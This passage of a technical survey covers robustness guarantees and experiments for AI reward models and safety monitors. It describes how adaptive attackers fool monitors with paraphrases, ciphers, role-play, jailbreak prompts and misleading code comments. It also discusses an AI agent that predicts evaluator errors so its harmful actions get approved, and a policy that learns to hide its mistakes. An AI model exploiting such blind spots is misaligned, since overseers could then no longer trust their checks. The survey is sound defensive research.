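Developers who want as much optimisation as best-of-512 provides could select the best of 8 responses, train the policy to imitate the selected ones, label a sample of its new responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Three rounds apply roughly the same amount of selection, since 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. If retraining brings the root-mean-square error back to 0.05 before each round, the bound on the expected error is 0.10 in every round, compared with 0.80 for a single selection from 512. But retraining is not guaranteed to succeed, because the new responses may be harder to judge, especially if the policy has learned to hide its mistakes.

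Steier's survey describes theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning in general. An algorithm that collects its own data can, with high probability, come within a chosen distance ε of the best policy. The amount of data it needs depends on the size of the problem but not on concentrability. With S situations, A possible actions and H steps, it needs about S·A·H³/ε² attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one prompt with a million possible responses and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million labels. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the amount of data depends on the number of features instead of the number of situations and actions, but developers have no guarantee that a language model's features meet this condition.

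These results also require the algorithm to explore. A policy optimised only for high scores will produce responses that the reward model overrates, which annotators will see and correct, but it will rarely produce responses that the model underrates, so those errors can persist. Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they search for overrated responses directly and train the reward model on them.

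Fresh labels give their strongest guarantee when developers use them to test the final policy. If annotators rate 10,000 independent responses from it on a 0–1 scale, the average rating is within 0.014 of its expected value with 95% confidence, by the same inequality that gives the margin for a single transformation. This holds however hard developers optimised the policy and however poor the reward model was. However, consistent annotator mistakes, such as a preference for padded answers, still bias the average, and the sample can miss a harmful response that the policy gives one time in a million.

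## Theorems about adversarially chosen inputs

An attacker who must apply the same transformation to every input is weaker than one who can choose a transformation for each input. The table shows how a monitor handles four unsafe requests that an attacker can disguise in four ways:

| | Paraphrase | Translation | Role-play | Long document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | missed | caught | caught | caught |
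| Request 2 | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Request 3 | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| Request 4 | caught | caught | caught | missed |

Each disguise fools the monitor on one request in four. An attacker who always uses the same disguise causes a 25% error rate, while one who looks at each request and picks the disguise that works on it causes a 100% error rate.

Let e(x, T) be 1 if the evaluator errs on input x after transformation T, and 0 otherwise. The two error rates are

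committed attacker: max over T of ( average over x of e(x, T) )

adaptive attacker: average over x of ( max over T of e(x, T) ).

The guarantees for transformation-invariant learning limit only the error rate that a committed attacker can cause, meaning one who builds the attack before seeing any particular input. Montasser and colleagues point out that some real attacks are built this way. Examples are printed patches that confuse image classifiers and attack text that works when added to many different requests.

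With k transformations, an evaluator's error rate against the adaptive attacker is at most k times its error rate against the committed attacker, because the share of inputs on which at least one transformation causes an error can't exceed the sum of the shares for each transformation. An evaluator that errs on at most 1% of inputs under each of reWordBench's 28 transformations therefore errs on at most 28% against an adaptive attacker. With 100 transformations at the same 1% rate, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

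Developers can also measure the adaptive error rate if the list is short enough to test in full. They apply every transformation to each test example and count an error if any copy fools the evaluator. Each example then gives a single result, so the margin of error with 10,000 examples is 1.4 points however long the list is. But attackers can use transformations that aren't on the list. A certificate covers every change within a stated budget.

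### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into one with certificates. They make many copies of the input, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and label the copies with the original classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

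Suppose there are two labels, and the original classifier labels noisy copies of an input correctly with probability p > 1/2. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same distance. To find out how much this shift could matter, Cohen and colleagues consider the worst classifier consistent with p. It is wrong on a share 1 − p of the original distribution, and these errors do the most harm where the shifted distribution is densest relative to the original. This relative density rises steadily in the direction of the attack, so the worst classifier is correct on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack and wrong on the other.

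Only noise in the direction of the attack can carry a copy across this boundary. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a share p of the original cloud to lie on the correct side, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. The attack reduces this distance by r, so the probability of a correct label falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is above 1/2 as long as r is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p of at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least about 2.33, so the radius is at least about 1.16.

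The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius, because for any change to the input that exceeds the certified radius, some classifier with the same p would fail.

Developers have to estimate p by sampling. Showing that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes at least 688 noisy copies, even if they all receive the same label. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the lower limit on p rises to 0.99993, but the radius increases only to 1.9.

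For images, a change of length 1 can alter one pixel by 255, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. On ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii required more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0.

The original classifier must recognise very noisy images, so developers train it on noisy copies, which is ordinary data augmentation. This contributes to the guarantee against an adaptive attacker only by raising p. The guarantee itself comes from adding noise again during use and taking the most common label, so training on noisy copies alone gives no certificate.

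This kind of noise would also work for a probe, because a probe's input is a vector of activations. But developers would still have to find out which prompts produce activations within the certified radius.

### Edits to text

Text changes in discrete steps, so certificates for text measure changes by the number of edits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) analyses a detector of harmful requests that masks each token (a word or part of a word) independently with probability β. If an attacker substitutes d tokens, the detector masks all of them with probability β^d, and the masked text is then the same as it would have been without the attack. The probability of a correct label can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d.

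If p is 0.99 and the correct label must keep a majority, β^d must be above 0.51. Masking half the tokens then certifies no substitutions, masking 75% certifies two, masking 90% certifies six, and masking 95% certifies 13. To certify 13, the detector must be 99% reliable when it can read only one token in 20.

Chen and colleagues prove that replacing tokens at random, instead of masking them, gives a radius at least as large for the same p. They used this method to certify a detector based on GPT-4o on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with an average radius of 2.02 substitutions. When the attacker could change only a padded section at the end of the prompt, a detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41.

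Attackers can also insert or delete words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers substitutions, insertions and deletions by deleting tokens at random. This works because random deletion can leave the same text from two inputs that share most of their words. If the detector deletes 90% of tokens and p is 0.99, it can certify six substitutions or six insertions, but 37 deletions.

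A detector that randomly deletes each word with probability 0.9 before classifying a text has a weaker guarantee against inserted words than against removed ones. Inserting r words is harmless only when the detector happens to delete them all, which has probability 0.9^r. If the attacker instead removes r words, every text the detector might then classify is one it could also have classified before. An original error of 1% can therefore grow to at most 1% / 0.9^r, which is still below 50% at r = 37. The weaker guarantee against insertion is inconvenient for monitors, because many attacks add text to a request.

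*AdaptDel* also raises the deletion rate for longer texts, which can lose more words and still be recognisable. On four tasks, including spam detection and sentiment analysis, this increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each certificate required 4,000 runs of the classifier.

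Such numbers are less impressive than they seem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token text has about 10^37 variants that differ in exactly six places. Nearly all are gibberish, and they don't include a fluent paraphrase that changes seven words. A single edit, such as removing "not", can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the certificate then guarantees that the verdict stays the same when it should change. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues describe edit distance as only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning.

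*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that uses no random noise. It erases tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on each remainder and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a request that the filter would flag on its own, one of the remainders is the original request, so the method still flags the prompt.

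This takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, it takes 166,751 runs. Running time is the method's main limitation, according to the paper. Accuracy on safe prompts also falls as the number of erased tokens grows, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. With 21 checks, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts could wrongly flag up to 21% of safe prompts.

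A certificate is most useful when the system limits attackers to the number of edits it covers. If a certificate covers six edits but users can type anything, an attacker can make more than six. The same certificate would be much more useful for a form that lets users change only six words of a fixed template.

### Conformal prediction under attack

Ordinary conformal calibration loses its coverage guarantee when an attacker alters the inputs, because the altered inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for changes up to a chosen size, but it produces larger prediction sets.

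Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, apply the smoothing formula to coverage itself. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image. If coverage on noisy images is c, an attack of length r can lower it to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). Developers who want 90% coverage under attack can therefore calibrate for a higher target. With σ = 0.5, the results for one type of network were:

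| Length of attack | Calibration target | Average set size, CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | Average set size, ImageNet (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 | 98 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 | 275 |

At a length of 0.75, the CIFAR-10 sets contained every label, which made them useless. This happened because Zargarbashi and colleagues used about 205 calibration images, and a target of 99.73% requires at least 369. More images would have made the sets smaller, though probably still too large for most purposes. On ImageNet, the sets contained all 1,000 labels at a length of 1.0.

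According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), earlier robust methods had to evaluate about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to keep the prediction sets reasonably small. The paper's method needs about 150 on CIFAR-10, because it records only whether each noisy score passes a threshold, and a proportion takes fewer samples to estimate precisely than an average score. It also computes only one certificate, while earlier methods computed at least one for every calibration or test input.

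The single-copy method is faster still. With a large image model, it processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under 3 minutes, while the 2025 method with 128 copies took nearly 6 hours and gave sets of similar size. The single-copy method's sets vary more from one run to the next, and its guarantee holds on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can choose a change that exploits it, so developers have to draw the noise after the attacker has submitted the input.

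The same approach is much less promising for text. If a detector masks 90% of tokens, two substitutions can lower coverage by up to 19 percentage points, so no calibration target is high enough to guarantee 90% coverage. If it masks 95% of tokens, the same guarantee requires a calibration target of 99.75%.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, take a more empirical approach and calibrate on images that they have attacked. If the real attack is of the same kind and strength, the calibration images and new images are exchangeable again. If its strength differs somewhat, coverage still stays close to the target. In their experiments, coverage remained between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths, and training the classifier on attacked images made the answer sets smaller.

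Their results depend on the attack they chose, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. A more thorough search within the same limits could reduce coverage further, and their theorems cover only weak attacks. The paper also reports that an earlier smoothing method missed its coverage target in preliminary trials where the attack changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. Such a change to a small colour image can have a length of 1.74, which may have been outside the range that the smoothing guarantee covered.

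### Two worlds with the same training data

Smoothing certificates guarantee that a verdict stays the same, not that it is correct. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, note that a classifier that gives every input the same label is always certifiably robust. A monitor that labels every input safe would therefore be certified on all of them, including the unsafe ones.

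Balcan and colleagues instead seek to guarantee that the evaluator's answers are correct. They assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of predictors, and they keep every predictor in the class that fits all the training labels. The evaluator answers only when all of these predictors agree. For example, suppose the true rule is a cut-off on a danger score. If the highest-scoring safe training example is at 0.40 and the lowest-scoring unsafe one is at 0.55, every cut-off between them fits the data. The evaluator can correctly label anything outside this range, but it must abstain inside it. An input at 0.70 has a reliability radius of 0.15, because an attacker who moved it there from less than 0.15 away must have started with an input above 0.55, which is unsafe.

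This evaluator gives the largest reliability radius possible at every input, because when two predictors both fit the data, the data can't be used to tell which is right. The method works well for simple classes, such as linear classifiers, under suitable assumptions about the distribution. A large neural network can usually fit the training data and still give either label to a new input, so an evaluator that required all such networks to agree would abstain on almost every input.

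The argument applies to any training method. Suppose the training data contains no messages in Morse code. In one world, all such messages are harmless. In another, they are all requests for malware, and every other label is the same as in the first world. The training data is identical in both, so developers get the same monitor. If it flags a Morse code message with probability q, its error rate on these messages is q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, so in one of the worlds it is wrong about them at least half the time. A larger model or a better optimiser doesn't help, because neither provides evidence about which world is real.

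Developers can rule out one of the worlds only with knowledge from outside the labelled data. If they know that decoding a message doesn't change its label, they can infer from a malware request labelled unsafe in plain English that the same request in Morse code is also unsafe. Data augmentation extends a guarantee in this way, because its list of transformations specifies which changes preserve the label.

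The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in all possible worlds. But a language model may have learned Morse code before it was trained as a monitor, and its actual error could then be far below 50%.

### Regions that a sample misses

Random sampling can easily leave such gaps. If a kind of input has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance that it is absent from 100,000 random samples is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

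If a kind of input has a probability of 1 in 100,000, developers need about 300,000 samples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. But there may be many such kinds. If there are 1,000, they make up only 1% of the traffic, and 100,000 samples would miss about 368 of them on average. Developers would need about a million samples for a 95% chance of seeing every kind. One example may not be enough to learn the correct label for the whole kind, and a test set of the same size can also miss some kinds.

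An attacker needs only one gap in the evaluator's coverage and can send inputs that ordinary users never would. If such an input has zero probability in the sampled traffic, no number of samples will include it. Developers have to generate it, find it by searching for attacks, or rely on an assumption that covers it.

### Impossibility theorems for unlabelled shifts

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled inputs from deployment, which may seem to offer a way around the two-worlds argument. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show that they don't always help. They consider three conditions:

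- the correct label for each input is the same in training and use
- the inputs in training and use look similar to the class of predictors
- some predictor in the class has a low error on both distributions.

The first condition is provably not enough when combined with only one of the others. The Morse code example shows why similarity matters. Each world may have a predictor that is right about every message, but a learner can't tell from the unlabelled messages which world is real.

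An example with 1,000 inputs, ranked by danger score, illustrates the case where no single predictor does well on both distributions. The training data contains only the even-numbered inputs, and the data in use contains only the odd-numbered ones. The predictors are cut-offs on the danger score. Any stretch of the ranking contains almost the same share of each set, so cut-offs can barely distinguish the two distributions. All the even-numbered inputs are safe, but the odd-numbered ones could be all safe or all unsafe, and again the developers can't tell which.

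In both examples, the deployment inputs never occur in training, so the density ratio is infinite. A known bound on the ratio would rule out both examples, but developers can't set such a bound for an attacker who chooses inputs freely.

Conformal methods have a related problem. Suppose a monitor must have at most a 5% chance of missing each individual unsafe conversation, whatever the distribution of conversations. Any conversation outside the calibration data could be unsafe, so the monitor must have at least a 95% chance of flagging each new one, even if it is harmless.

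Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) study a weaker requirement in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*. They ask for coverage within every group above a minimum size, without listing the groups. Suppose the monitor may miss at most 5% of the unsafe conversations in any group that makes up at least 1% of them. One such group is the 1% with the lowest danger scores, which the monitor is most likely to miss. To miss at most 5% of this group, the monitor can miss at most 0.05% of all unsafe conversations. This takes at least 1,999 calibration examples, compared with 19 for an average miss rate of 5%, and the lower threshold causes many more false alarms. Foygel Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs practically never repeat, no method without further assumptions can do much better than lowering the overall miss rate this way.

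Another possible defence is to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to a person. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no detector trained only on familiar inputs can approach the best possible performance on every kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose 10% of ordinary conversations involve role-play. If all attacks also use role-play, the detector may do best to flag it, but if no attacks do, flagging it only causes false alarms. The detector can't learn which is true because its training data is the same in both cases.

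When the two kinds of input don't overlap, detection is learnable for standard neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a large enough network could in principle memorise every familiar input and flag everything else. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, so detection is learnable in theory. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of exactly 100 tokens, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a realistic amount of data. Detectors can still work well in practice when attacks look clearly different from ordinary traffic.

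These limits remain even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers have proved others that depend on computing power being limited. Their proofs assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and puzzles with a guaranteed minimum solving time exist. Under these assumptions, a model's trainer can hide flaws that no efficient test of its outputs will find, and some harmful prompts can pass any filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. Nobody has proved or refuted either assumption.

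### When the judged system can choose the errors

Most of the positive theorems bound an error rate by some small ε. The alignment team at UK AISI explains in its research agenda that this may not be enough, because standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the data distribution, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI system might control when they happen.

Suppose an evaluator reviews a million actions by an AI agent, 100 of them harmful, and is wrong about 0.1% of the million, or 1,000 actions. If the errors are unrelated to harm, the evaluator misses 0.1 harmful actions on average. But if the agent can predict the errors, it can take harmful actions only where the evaluator will approve them, so the evaluator could miss all 100 with the same 0.1% error rate.

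If developers train an agent on an evaluator's scores, the agent can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors without a copy of the evaluator or an explicit plan.

An evaluator can respond by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. This leaves fewer errors to exploit, but the theorems on detection limit how reliably the evaluator can recognise such inputs. An attacker can also overwhelm the human reviewers by sending many strange but harmless inputs. AISI points out that abstention also deprives developers of the refused cases as training material. It lists as an open problem how to let a system abstain while guaranteeing that its overseer still learns enough.

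Developers can also limit the damage from each error. If an agent can pay out at most $100 per transaction and $1,000 per day, losses can't exceed $1,000 per day even if the evaluator is wrong every time. This limit doesn't depend on ε or on who chooses the errors. Such a limit is harder to set for an agent that gives medical advice or writes software, because the consequences of a single approved action can vary widely. AISI asks whether theory could connect an adversary's influence to the severity of the worst failure, from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose.

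Limits on the number of attempts work against attackers who search by trial and error. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with five attempts has a 5% chance. Developers have to enforce the limit across accounts, since an attacker with 60 accounts and five attempts on each still gets 300 attempts. The limit does little if the attacker can practise on a similar evaluator elsewhere, and it doesn't stop a system that can already identify inputs that will pass.

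UK AISI also suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response decides the outcome. If three independent answers are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But three copies of the same model may all fail on the same input, and if they do so deliberately, the majority is wrong as often as each copy.

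## Controlled experiments on reward models

Researchers test reward models by rewriting a preference pair without changing which response is better, then checking whether the model's ranking changes. To compare training methods, they train several reward models that differ only in their data or loss. These experiments don't rely on the theorems' assumptions about the model, but they test only the shifts the researchers thought to include.

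### Rewording the same pairs

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard reward model test with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. Nine of the transformations use fixed templates, such as one that places ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. The other nine apply only to code, maths or safety prompts.

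The researchers tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters that were among the best on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven score each response separately, and three are language models that read both responses and choose one. For eight of the transformations, the table shows the average of the paper's results across the ten models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Transformation | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Lowest accuracy after |
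|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around every text | 88% | 88% | 74% |
| One letter missing in 30% of words | 87% | 84% | 72% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths | 89% | 79% | 53% |
| Better response quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 88% | 71% | 44% |
| One of four jailbreak prompts | 89% | 71% | 8% |
| Prompt in a simple cipher (Rot-13) | 88% | 66% | 28% |
| Other response's code added after the final return statement | 91% | 43% | 13% |
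| "# bad" on each line of the better code, "# good" on the worse | 91% | 32% | 10% |

With the misleading comments, eight of the ten models did worse than guessing, so the comments evidently influenced them more than the code did. In RewardBench's maths problems, the better answer always puts its result in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had learned to reward the box.

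Even a milder change, paraphrasing, lowered the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter model from 83% to 68%. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench accuracy could easily choose the wrong one.

The correct ranking is certain for some transformations and doubtful for others. Code after a return statement never runs, so adding it can't change which program works. For back-translation, speech errors and deleted words, Wu and colleagues required the new text's embedding to be close to the original's, but a text with the opposite meaning could still meet this requirement. They checked only a few transformed texts by hand. In the quoted-response test, the user asks the model to ignore a text and the "better" response repeats it word for word, so some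 people might reasonably prefer the other response. In a second cipher test, the printed instructions give a shift of 13 letters, but the actual shift is two. If the models received the same instructions, part of the fall in accuracy comes from this mistake.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained three versions of a reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with numerical ratings. Let s be the rating of a response, a the model's score for it, and b the model's score for a paraphrase of it. The losses were:

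- standard training: (a − s)²
- added paraphrases: (a − s)² + (b − s)²
- paraphrase penalty: (a − s)² + 10(a − b)².

Suppose the rating is 3. A model that scores the response 2.5 and its paraphrase 3.5 has a loss of 0.5 with added paraphrases and 10.25 with the penalty. A model that scores both texts 2 has a loss of 2 with added paraphrases and 1 with the penalty. Adding paraphrases therefore favours the first model, whose scores are closer to the rating, while the penalty favours the second, which gives both texts the same score.

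The table shows accuracy on the original pairs, then on the transformed pairs. Chat Hard contains conversations in which the better response is difficult to identify.

| Subset | Standard training | Added paraphrases | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 93.0% / 80.8% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% / 54.1% | 67.5% / 54.6% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 79.8% / 72.6% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
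| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 85.2% / 67.0% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the transformations lowered accuracy by 16.6 points with standard training, 12.9 with added paraphrases and 8.7 with the penalty. The penalty roughly halved the drop, but more than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by only 3.6 points. On Safety, the penalty reduced the drop from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though the model became less accurate on both kinds of pair. A smaller drop therefore does not by itself show that a reward model has improved.

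Wu and colleagues give more weight to accuracy on the transformed pairs, because a model could do well on the original pairs by memorising the benchmark. Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the differences here, since all three versions started from the same model and trained on HelpSteer2. Developers who expect mostly clean inputs would give up some accuracy for robustness they may not need.

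More surprisingly, training on paraphrases helped with other transformations. With paraphrases left out of the test, the drops on Chat Hard were 17.1, 13.3 and 8.9 points. On paraphrases alone, the drops were 6.6, 6.8 and 6.4 points, so the training barely helped there, possibly because responses in Chat Hard differ in small details that a paraphrase can erase. The original label would then be wrong, and no training method could recover the ranking.

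Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the paraphrase test is also not independent of the training data. The other 27 transformations were absent from training, although back-translation is close to paraphrasing.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the benefit extended to a policy's outputs by using best-of-N selection with 64 responses per prompt and by fine-tuning a policy on responses selected this way. The penalised reward model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons against those of the standard one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the judge, so the gain could partly reflect its bias toward certain wording. Among responses of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for selection and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. With 100 to 250 samples per comparison, the margin of error is 6 to 10 points, so the fine-tuned policy's gain could easily be due to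 chance.

### Combining responses from different prompts

Reward models can also learn to favour features such as length, which a paraphrase may leave unchanged. In 2024, Tianqi Liu and colleagues proposed robust reward model training (RRM) as a remedy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes RRM as comparing responses to one prompt with random responses to other prompts.

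For example, the prompt might ask for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected response is a guide to baking bread that is long and neatly formatted but doesn't answer the question.

Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the original comparisons but only half of the added ones. With seven added pairs for every original pair, the longer response wins 52.5% of all comparisons, so length barely predicts the winner. The added labels are also reliable, because a random response rarely answers the prompt. But irrelevant responses are easy to recognise, so the reward model learns little from these pairs about subtle differences between relevant responses.

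### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which creates pairs of responses that differ in one quality, such as factual accuracy. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, then rewrites a good response to make it worse in one of them, or a poor response to make it better in one. For the ocean question, a new pair might have "Dolphin and shark" as the better response and "Dolphin and camel" as the worse one.

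Rewriting can also change irrelevant features. A response that loses some of its facts usually becomes shorter, so a reward model could learn to penalise short responses instead of missing facts. Crome therefore attaches the same two responses to an unrelated question, such as how to repair a bicycle tyre, and labels them a tie. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss on a tied pair is

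−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ],

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. The reward model has to value the facts when they answer the question and ignore the difference in length when neither response does. Developers don't need to know in advance which irrelevant features to remove.

Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the new responses. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, first the average over all four subsets and then Safety and Chat Hard:

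| Base model | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% / 69.3% / 58.9% | 83.5% / 73.1% / 69.2% | 85.5% / 84.1% / 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% / 68.0% / 46.3% | 78.2% / 72.4% / 59.7% | 80.8% / 78.9% / 58.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% / 50.2% / 38.3% | 67.0% / 50.1% / 49.3% | 72.5% / 60.0% / 53.6% |

Crome's largest and most consistent advantage over RRM was on Safety. On Chat Hard, it was less accurate than RRM for two of the three base models.

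Srivastava and colleagues also recreated 23 of the reWordBench transformations, because the original data was not yet public. With a Gemma-2-9B reward model that compares the two responses directly, Crome was the most accurate on 21 of them. Its advantage over RRM came mostly from higher overall accuracy. When an open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the training data, average accuracy was 20.6 points lower on the transformed benchmarks than on the originals with standard training, 17.9 points lower with RRM and 17.3 points lower with Crome.

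The training data didn't include these transformations, but the researchers compared several kinds of tied pair on the same two benchmarks. Attaching responses to unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best method was to rewrite the worse response to match the better one in quality and label the two a tie. Every kind of tied pair gave better results than using none. The researchers warn that tied pairs made from paraphrases can have wrong labels, because a rewrite may accidentally change a response's quality.

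Crome's filter can make labelling errors more common. After a verification step, it keeps new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about, because these are more informative for training. But a correct ranking also looks wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the new labels are wrong and the ordinary reward model identifies the truly better response 80% of the time. Its ranking then contradicts the label on 19% of all pairs because the model is wrong and on 4% because the label is wrong. If Crome kept only these pairs, 17% of them would have wrong labels.

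The tie labels are also questionable when a response contains dangerous content. If one response explains how to make a weapon and the other refuses, they are not equally good answers, even to an unrelated question about bicycles. The gains on Safety suggest that these labels did little damage overall.

In the policy test, Gemma-2-9B wrote up to 32 responses to each RewardBench prompt, each reward model chose one, and GPT-4 judged the choices. With 32 responses, Crome's choice won 45% of comparisons against RRM's and lost 22%, with the rest tied. Crome also reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, while the refusal rate on harmless prompts was similar. The reward models only selected among responses from a fixed policy, so these experiments don't show whether Crome's scores would stay reliable if a policy were trained on them.

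### Using the reward model to find its own errors

Crome rewrites responses without using a particular reward model's mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which searches for those mistakes directly. It searches separately for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

To find a good response with a low score, REFORM uses a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it considers the five tokens that the policy rates most likely and chooses the one with the lowest value of

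r̂(text so far + token) − α · log π(token),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and π is the policy's probability. The policy keeps the response good, the score term steers it towards a mistake, and the last term favours fluent text. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens and contradict its own explanation.) To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the score.

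In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's rejected response suggests cat litter and scores 0.7. REFORM found a clumsy, misspelled refusal that scores −3.6, although annotators who care about harmlessness should prefer it. The new training pair therefore ranks the refusal above the cat litter suggestion.

In REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang create variants only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. They add the variants that reverse the ranking to the data and retrain the reward model from scratch. According to the text, this adds 5% to the data, but the paper's table shows a 10% increase on both datasets, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs on one and from 73,907 to 81,297 on the other. Creating one good and one bad variant for each selected pair would explain the 10%, but only if every variant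 reversed the ranking. Pathmanathan and Huang report that many of the bad variants did not, so the table may include variants that were later filtered out. Either way, REFORM uses far less data than the version of RRM in the same comparison, which had eight times the original amount.

The researchers tested the reward models by making preferred responses longer or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with standard training or RRM, but it fell slightly more under capitalisation. These shifts may not have been new to the REFORM model, because the paper's examples of its training data include misspelled, capitalised and verbose responses.

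Some of the test labels are doubtful too. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether REFORM's variants kept their intended class, but they describe no similar check of the test texts. One "verbose" test response begins by restating the user's question at great length. The standard reward model gave this response −15.4. What appears to be the REFORM model gave it 4.5, higher than the 3.8 it gave the original answer. The higher score counts as robustness on this benchmark, but many readers would prefer the original answer.

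REFORM's accuracy on unchanged pairs was 62.7% on one dataset and 67.0% on the other, compared with 63.3% and 68.8% for standard training. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these differences are too small to interpret. Retraining from scratch was important, because fine-tuning the old reward model on the new pairs alone reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

Gemini rated policies trained on REFORM's scores about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang note that their starting policies don't produce such misspellings and other oddities, and that training keeps a policy close to its starting point. The policies therefore had little opportunity to exploit the errors that REFORM corrects, so the results are better evidence that the extra data did no harm than that it prevents exploitation.

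### Training a policy to find overrated responses

Bukharin and colleagues give the search more freedom. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to produce responses that one reward model overrates. Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from another reward model. The attacking policy maximises

r₁ − λ·r₂,

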